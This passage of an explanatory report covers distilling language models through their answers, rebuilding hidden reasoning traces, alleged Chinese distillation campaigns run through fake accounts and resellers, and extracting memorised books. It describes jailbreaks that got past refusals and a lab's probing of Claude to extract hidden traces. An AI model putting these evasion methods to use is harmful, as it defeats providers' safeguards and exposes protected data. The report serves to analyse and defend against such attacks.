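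A small model can also learn by attempting problems itself, but imitation appears to work better. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons from developers' own reports. DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across several tests, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning. The French developer Mistral found a much smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91.

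### Six methods under the same conditions

More elaborate methods have appeared since, but their developers tested them on different models and questions, which made their claims hard to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore tested six methods under the same conditions. The target was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each copy started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each method could send 1,000 queries and see only the target's text responses.

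SeqKD, Model Leeching and QEDKS apply the text objective directly, but differ in their queries and in how much of each response they keep. The other three methods also use the surrogate's own responses. SODA trains a SeqKD surrogate to prefer the target's responses to its own, GAD rewards the surrogate for responses that a second network misclassifies as the target's, and LoRD repeatedly compares two of the surrogate's responses with the target's.

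| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Similarity to target | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Accuracy is again the six-test average. Similarity is how closely free-form responses to 3,000 other prompts match, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one, so lower is better.

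No method leads on all three measures. Plain imitation with SeqKD matches or beats the three more complicated methods on accuracy, since SODA's lead of 0.02 points is negligible. Results differ widely between tests, which the averages do not show. GAD had the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 86.05 per cent, but scored only 35.10 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which Model Leeching scored 63.35 per cent.

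Sending more queries did not reliably help either. Liu and colleagues ran four of the methods with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries:

| Method | Accuracy at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Similarity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 / 61.10 / 60.54 | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86 / 61.12 / 61.44 | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 / 61.05 / 56.30 | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
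| QEDKS | 59.88 / 59.10 / 57.69 | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |

At 10,000 queries, SeqKD's surrogate had also become badly repetitive, with 46 per cent of its four-token sequences repeating earlier ones. The team did not retune the training set-up for each number of queries, so this may reflect the set-up more than any limit on what a model can learn from answers.

The surrogates did about as well after 100 examples as after 1,000, which suggests that most of the 61 per cent was due to what the starting model could already do. Liu and colleagues give no score for that model before training, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much skill each one transfers.

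The ranking of methods also depends on the models. For its defence experiments, the team used a 72-billion-weight Qwen target and a 7-billion-weight Qwen surrogate that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Without any defence, QEDKS reached 63.34 per cent, compared with 57.62 for SeqKD and 57.68 for SODA. Its generated questions may have helped. But QEDKS also went through its examples twice, with a learning rate ten times that of SeqKD, and a surrogate without instruction tuning may simply have needed the more intensive training.

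### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

In one AIME problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a pile. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to find for how many starting sizes up to 2,024 Bob can always win, and the answer is 809. A surrogate trained on the answer alone learns to write "809" after this question, which does not help it solve a problem about a different game.

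Muennighoff and colleagues print a solution in which their s1 model works through small piles and finds that the player to move loses at sizes 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on. These are the multiples of five and the numbers two greater than a multiple of five. The model then counts 404 sizes of the first form and 405 of the second. Each step follows from the text before it and uses a method that the surrogate could apply to other problems. Writing out the steps also gives the surrogate more computation for each problem, because a language model runs its whole network again for every token.

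Imitating successful traces also saves the copier computation, because the student does not have to repeat the unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, which raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this took 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or over 5 million attempts.

### Rebuilding hidden traces

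Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much protection a provider gains by showing only answers and short summaries of the reasoning. Their method, Trace Inversion, uses another model to write a plausible reasoning trace leading to the target model's answer.

The inversion model learns from a helper, a different reasoning model whose traces are public. The researchers collected the helper's traces and answers for 10,000 questions and had another model summarise each trace. They then trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to reconstruct the trace $t$ from the question $x$, the answer $y$ and the summary $b$, by minimising

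$$-\log p_I(t \mid x, y, b)$$

Next, they collected the target's answers and summaries for another 10,000 questions and had the inversion model write a trace for each. They then trained the surrogate to produce each invented trace followed by the target's real answer. A second version doesn't use the summaries.

The first experiment used R1 as the target because its real traces are available for comparison. The helper was a much weaker 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1. The rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens, against about 6,131 for the real ones. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight Qwen surrogate scored 28.3 per cent before training, 36.3 after training on the rebuilt traces and 43.7 after training on R1's real traces. The rebuilt traces produced about half the gain of the real ones. Without summaries, the score was 29.7. Training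 on R1's answers alone lowered the score to 21.6.

The second target was GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model whose traces are hidden. These are the Qwen surrogate's scores, in per cent:

| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
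| Rebuilt traces, weak helper | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as helper | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| R1's own traces, no queries to the target | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

The rebuilt traces look most impressive when compared with the target's answers and summaries, which badly damaged the surrogate when it was trained on them. Its scores near zero probably mean that it had stopped answering in the form the tests expect. The gains over the untrained surrogate are smaller. Traces rebuilt with the weak helper raised its score by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, but lowered it by 3.3 on programming. The helper itself scored 81.4 per cent on MATH500 and 32.6 per cent on JEEBench, so a copier would have done at least as well by using that free model directly.

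The gains are larger with R1 as the helper, but training on R1's own traces worked as well on JEEBench without any queries to GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that R1 is about as strong as the target. They expect the method to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model with public traces. Their results with R1 as the target support this, though the weak helper in that test had been distilled from R1 and so may have been unusually good at imitating it. None of the surrogates came near GPT-5.4 mini's scores of 91.4 per cent on MATH500 and 85.1 per cent on JEEBench.

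With R1 as the helper, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the surrogate's MATH500 score from 67.0 to 80.8 per cent and its JEEBench score from 38.8 to 44.5. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost 173.28 dollars.

Answers and summaries failed in these tests, but in OpenAI's internal experiments, students learned a good deal from the material that users can see. Both results may be right, because that material also included interactions with tools and the tests were in cybersecurity. Providers also have to keep the real traces secret, and in August 2026 researchers reported flaws in how providers protected hidden reasoning.

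### What the answers cost

A set of answers as large as DeepSeek's is fairly cheap to buy. Suppose a copier wants 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, and the provider charges 20 dollars per million output tokens:

$$800{,}000 \times 5{,}000 = 4 \text{ billion tokens}, \qquad 4{,}000 \times \$20 = \$80{,}000$$

The total cost is proportional to the assumed price. At the 4.50 dollars that Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 mini, the same answers would cost 18,000 dollars. The answer length is realistic for reasoning problems, since the 804,745 examples in *DeepSeek-R1* average 5,355 tokens. Generating those examples would cost about 86,000 dollars at the assumed price.

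The calculation also assumes that the copier keeps every answer. If it had to discard three out of four as wrong or unsuitable, it would pay 320,000 dollars. The questions would add only 800 dollars, at 200 tokens each and 5 dollars per million input tokens. Hidden reasoning makes a larger difference, because providers may charge for reasoning tokens they do not show. A copier could pay for 5,000 tokens and receive only a few hundred.

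A smaller, carefully chosen set costs far less. At the same length and price, 1,000 answers would cost 100 dollars. But Muennighoff and colleagues generated traces for all 59,000 questions before choosing their 1,000, and generating all of those would cost 5,900 dollars.

These sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gives for a large training run, but the two are not directly comparable. The copier needs a capable starting model, and somebody has to pay for its pre-training. The copier also has to pay for staff and for training the surrogate, and it has to obtain 800,000 answers without the provider cutting off its access.

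### Whether safeguards carry over

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a crime, and a surrogate can learn this caution by imitation. Gudibande and colleagues gave their surrogates prompts that tend to draw out offensive text and found that the responses became less toxic as the amount of imitation data increased. The surrogates had learned to decline in much the same way as ChatGPT. But this was a single experiment from 2023 that measured offensive language, so it provides little evidence about whether a surrogate would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

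The result also depended on the training data, which included a wide range of ordinary conversations. A copier who asks only for solutions to mathematics and programming problems will collect few refusals, so the surrogate will have few examples of caution to imitate. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions for its reasoning data, and a copier who did the same would discard even those few refusals along with the wrong answers. The surrogate would then rely on whatever safeguards its starting model had.

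Some safeguards operate outside the target model's weights. DeepSeek's hosted service adds a separate system that screens requests and responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in safety tests, 25.2 per cent of R1's responses were unsafe without this system and 8.5 per cent with it. When the testers added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals, the figures were 85.9 and 4.3 per cent. A surrogate trained on such a service's answers might learn to imitate some of its refusals, but it would not include the screening system. The copier would have to build one, and anyone who obtained the surrogate's weights could run the model without it.

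## The reported campaigns against commercial models

Between January 2025 and November 2026, American AI developers, officials and members of Congress accused at least eight Chinese companies of training models on answers from American models. Most of the figures come from the accusers, who have not published the records behind them. The figures are usually counts of exchanges, each of which is one request and the model's answer.

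### The first accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had just released R1, which seemed to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Investors' reaction reduced the market value of the chip designer Nvidia by 593 billion dollars, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek rocked Silicon Valley in January 2025* (2026). The cost comparison would have been less impressive if R1 had depended on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI released little of its evidence. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to copy American models, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

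In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was under 1 per cent of the total but more than twice the 59,029 questions that Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini for s1.

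MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought skill in programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In other requests, DeepSeek asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these alternatives to train its models to avoid censored topics.

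Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other providers. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and that data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and later checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

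Two further accusations followed that summer. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic said that operators tied to Alibaba's Qwen team had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*). Both claims about K3 could be partly true, since a model with a new architecture can still train on another model's answers.

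### The government advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also recommended defences to American providers.

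AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* notes that the advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations. For several companies, the agencies named both the source models and the model that benefited. They said that Moonshot had used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3, and that StepFun had used various Claude and GPT models for Step 4. By the middle of 2026, according to CyberInsider's account of the advisory, Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

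The dates in the passage on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the entry "GPT-4 Mini" were available before R1.

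The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, according to ITPro. Patria.cz's *Před rokem DeepSeek šokoval svět AI*, which draws on a CNBC report, counts seven releases in the eleven months after R1, all updates to V3 or R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 to train V3.2, but both came out after mid-2025, when the period given by the agencies ends.

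This reading also conflicts with what the agencies say about cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and most of the listed models could not have contributed to that version. DeepSeek could have trained it on answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the agencies do not say how many such answers it used.

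The lists also mix forbidden and permitted uses. Moonshot's includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download and run.

### Anthropic's figures of September 2026

Two days after the advisory, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
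|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Alibaba's total covers some of the same weeks as the June letter, so the two can't simply be added. At the answer length and price assumed in the previous section, 151 million answers would cost about 15 million dollars. The actual cost could be quite different, because Anthropic does not say how long the answers were and says that some accounts used stolen payment cards and credentials.

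The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how many new training examples a company obtained. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude judge other models' answers and write tasks and tests. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and Anthropic does not say whether its exchange total for Alibaba includes that work.

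Anthropic's account does not clearly support the government's claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic reports that almost all of the customer requests Moonshot passed to Claude in one ten-day period went to Opus models, which are less advanced than Fable. It also says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up after Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. The government may have other evidence, since Kratsios said Moonshot had switched between several means of access.

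### Accounts, resellers and other people's conversations

The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, often called transfer stations, which run large pools of accounts under false identities. The agencies add that Chinese companies also went through cloud platforms and services that offer many models through one interface, and that they bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Spreading requests over many accounts kept the traffic on each one fairly low:

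| Case | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 in one day |
| Zhipu's trace collection, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800, or 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270, or 13 a day |

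Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns in its February disclosure lasted. Over two months, an account with 670 exchanges would average 11 a day, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. A limit on each account would therefore have done little to stop these campaigns, so providers have to look for links between accounts. The 3,500 accounts in the third row are the count for Alibaba's busiest day, not for all 151 million exchanges. On that day, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock. A person could not do that, but legitimate customers also automate requests, so volume alone does not prove distillation.

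These are averages, and a few accounts may have sent most of the traffic. Resellers also make it hard to tell who originated a request. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions but does not explain how it divided the traffic on shared accounts.

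Some companies collected Claude's answers while serving their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some requests for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of them for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of programming tools. A company that does this doesn't need to invent prompts, because its customers supply realistic ones.

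Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic began when a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect conversations for this purpose.

A company can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' chats. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller of its own, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations. The affected users had often shared confidential material. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

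Several of these laboratories wanted Claude's hidden reasoning traces as well as its answers. One of them sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways of extracting the traces. Claude's safeguards blocked most of these requests, but the laboratory used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since changed its systems to make the traces harder to extract.

### Evidence from Chinese documents

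*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, presents a Reuters review published in November 2026 of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence is valuable because much of it comes from people who used the American models rather than from the companies that own them.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University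 and the delivery company Meituan later used GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents to train a smaller model to do the same.

These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, trained models on OpenAI's outputs and said so openly. But the one dataset whose size Reuters gives is far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic reports, and Reuters does not report that any of the three projects used fake accounts. The papers also do not show that Alibaba built its main Qwen models this way. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, particularly in manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

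On 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They also criticised American firms for supplying data to Chinese developers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies, which prepare examples for training. Their sales differ from distillation because the companies provide the data willingly.

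The committees' finding is not fully independent of the earlier accusations, because the committees drew on the September advisory and consulted leading AI developers. They also asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for documents and briefings, but these three companies used Chinese models and would not necessarily know how Chinese developers had trained them. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

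### From queries to a better model

The accusations often combine three claims: that a company queried an American model, that it trained a particular model on the answers, and that the answers explain that model's quality. The evidence for the queries is fairly strong. Several American developers have reported them, Anthropic describes individual cases in some detail, and some Chinese researchers have published accounts of their own queries. The exact numbers are less certain because they depend on how Anthropic attributed traffic from shared accounts.

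A provider normally can't see how its customers train their models, so it is harder to show what a company did with the answers. In some cases, however, the requests revealed the use. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu had Claude clean captured traces for use in training its GLM models. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the collected material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows this or report any test of those models that would confirm it.

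The most disputed claim is how much distillation has improved Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. No independent researcher appears to have published an estimate of how much distillation contributed. The most direct way to measure this would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, but only the Chinese developers know exactly what data they used.

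Published experiments show that either explanation is possible. Training on R1's traces greatly improved smaller models (see the previous section), and the Chinese laboratories could have made similar gains with Claude's. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that a laboratory can develop strong reasoning without imitating another model's traces, though R1-Zero's starting model may have learned something from text generated by American models.

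Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it does not give the results. It also has an interest in how large such gains appear, because it supports export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that Chinese laboratories' advances depend significantly on American models and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for those controls.

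Evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Zhipu improved its model's hacking skills by copying another model's solutions. Anthropic reported that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles, collected solutions from another American developer's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest public model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The copied solutions may have contributed to this skill, but Zhipu may also have trained its model by having it attempt the puzzles itself.

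Tests of the finished models don't settle the question either. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and lagged behind the best American models. A laboratory that relied on copying those models would probably trail them, but so would one with fewer advanced chips.

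### China's reply and the charge of double standards

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's accusations baseless on 9 September, according to a translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It also objected to "overly broad geographic restrictions" in American companies' user agreements, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

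*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, says the agencies gave no evidence. The criticism is fair for the passage on DeepSeek, which names models and skills but includes no request records or account data that an outsider could check. It applies less well to Anthropic's report, which gives specific methods, dates and numbers of accounts but also omits the underlying records.

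The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. Its statement named no company or report. American researchers have used Chinese models' outputs. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues, many of them at American universities, trained s1.1 on R1's traces. In a better-known commercial case, Anysphere, which makes the programming product Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Anysphere started from weights that Moonshot had published rather than distilling Kimi's answers.

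The comparison depends largely on permission. The ministry says China's open models are available to companies around the world, including American ones, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. An American company that trains on a Chinese model's answers as the model's licence allows uses the same technique as the accused companies, but with the owner's consent. The accusations against the Chinese companies also involve false identities, stolen credentials and forwarding customers' conversations without disclosing it. Defending distillation as a technique does not address these accusations.

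Another objection is that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. Their pre-training data includes large amounts of text from the public internet, and writers and publishers have sued both OpenAI and Anthropic for using their work without permission. The developers can reply that Claude's customers agree to terms that forbid training a rival model, whereas many of the writers had no contract with the developers. A writer could answer that a distiller who buys access at least pays for the answers, while the developers paid nothing for much of their training text.

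## Getting proprietary data back out of a model

A model's answers can also contain parts of its training text. A copier who extracts that text gets the documents themselves, which may be worth more to their owner than any skill a model learned from them.

### Why models memorise

Training makes each token more probable after the text that precedes it. In ordinary prose, the same words are followed by different text in different documents. Medical records continue the words "the patient was admitted with" in thousands of ways, so no single continuation becomes very likely. But a passage that appears hundreds of times in the training data, such as a software licence or the opening of a famous novel, continues the same way each time, so the model may eventually give nearly all its probability to the exact next word at every point in the passage.

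Distinctive text, such as an email address, needs fewer repetitions because it has fewer competing continuations. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments with "canaries", marker phrases that researchers insert into training data. Models leaked a phrase at a higher rate the more they were exposed to it during training.

Developers can remove repeated passages before training, which is called deduplication. A simple program computes a short fingerprint of each passage and keeps only one passage per fingerprint. This misses a reprint with one corrected typo, so more thorough programs look for long runs of shared words. Deduplication can't help with a passage that appears only once but is distinctive enough for the model to memorise. Developers also reintroduce repetition if they train on the same data several times.

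### The chance of recovering a passage

Suppose a copier gives the target the start of a passage, $x$, and wants the next $L$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_L$. If the target samples each token from its probabilities, the chance that it writes exactly those tokens is

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change the chance that a model will reproduce a whole passage. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the model will reproduce a 50-token passage 61 per cent of the time. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, and at 0.5 it is about one in a quadrillion.

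A copier can also try more than once. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p = 0.01$, 69 attempts give an even chance of success and 459 give a 99 per cent chance. A test that tries each passage only once would usually miss this memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual test makes only one attempt per passage. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it writes the other 50 exactly.

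The formula assumes that the model chooses tokens at random. If it always picks the most likely token, repeating the request usually produces the same answer. The formula also ignores the difficulty of recognising a success. Researchers can compare the output with the original passage, but a company looking for a competitor's unpublished price list would have to pick the real one out of dozens of plausible fakes. The company would also need to know how the list begins, or find some other prompt that makes the model produce it.

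### From GPT-2 to whole books

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered exact training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper also showed that extraction succeeds more often on larger models.

Nasr and colleagues extended this to ChatGPT in 2023, as Ahmed and colleagues recount. They got past the model's safeguards and made it produce training text in response to prompts unrelated to that text. They did not have ChatGPT's training data, so they compared its output with text that its developer had probably used. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

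In 2025, Cooper and colleagues studied models with public weights and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some copyrighted books so thoroughly that it could reproduce nearly the whole text from a short opening.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried thirteen books on four commercial models, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, and divided the total by the book's length. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

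| Model | Share of book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the opening when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the team used a jailbreak, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter. The team recovered more text from GPT-4.1 by restarting at each chapter, so the 4.0 per cent figure understates how much the model had memorised.

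The results varied greatly between books. Claude reproduced at least 94 per cent of four: this one, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent, and none of the models could continue the opening of Courtney Milan's novel *The Duchess War*. The longest near-verbatim passages, in words, show how uneven memorisation can be:

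| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

Fame and free availability don't fully explain the pattern. *Frankenstein* is in the public domain, yet the longest passage Gemini reproduced from it was only 448 words. Part of the difference may come from the experiment, because the team had tuned Gemini's settings on the Harry Potter book. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced was about 3,700 words.

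As a control, the team tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data. None of the models could continue it, which supports the team's conclusion that they reproduced the other books from memory and not from anything in the requests.

The figures are not a ranking of the models or an average for books in general. The team used different settings for each model, mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, and chose mainly books that Llama had memorised. They ran the main experiments in August and September 2025, and the developers have since released newer models. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the team checked again in December 2025.

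Popular books are also an easier target than most proprietary data. Many copies circulate online, and the researchers had the originals to start from and check against. A company's internal manual may appear in the training data once, if at all. But someone who wants a novel can buy it for much less than 120 dollars, while a rival may have no other way to get the manual.

### Filtering the output

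Providers can compare a model's output with an index of protected works and stop an answer that matches too closely. Ahmed and colleagues encountered a similar safeguard in Gemini, whose API sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material. They still recovered most of the Harry Potter book.

An output filter can protect only the texts in its index. If it requires exact matches, it will miss near-verbatim copies, but a looser standard will block more legitimate quotations. Filtering also leaves memorised passages in the weights, which matters in copyright cases and means that anyone who later obtains the model may be able to extract them.

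Even a perfect filter for copied wording would let facts through. When the team asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it produced no near-verbatim passage long enough to count, but it wrote a version of the opening scene with the book's characters and much of its plot. Most of a novel's value is in its wording, but the facts in a supplier list or chemical recipe may be worth as much as the document itself.

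### Fine-tuning data and differential privacy

Companies often fine-tune a general model on a small private dataset, such as records of customer support calls. Training may repeat this dataset several times, and each record makes up a much larger share of it than it would of a pre-training collection. Memorisation is therefore a particular concern if outsiders can query the finished model.

Alignment data, which teaches a model how to respond, includes example answers and refusals, and human judgements about which of two answers is better. A rival can often obtain much of the data's effect through distillation, without recovering the dataset. The human judgements are harder to recover than the examples because the model learns from them without learning to write them out.

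Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in a single record, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $E$ any set of possible results. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

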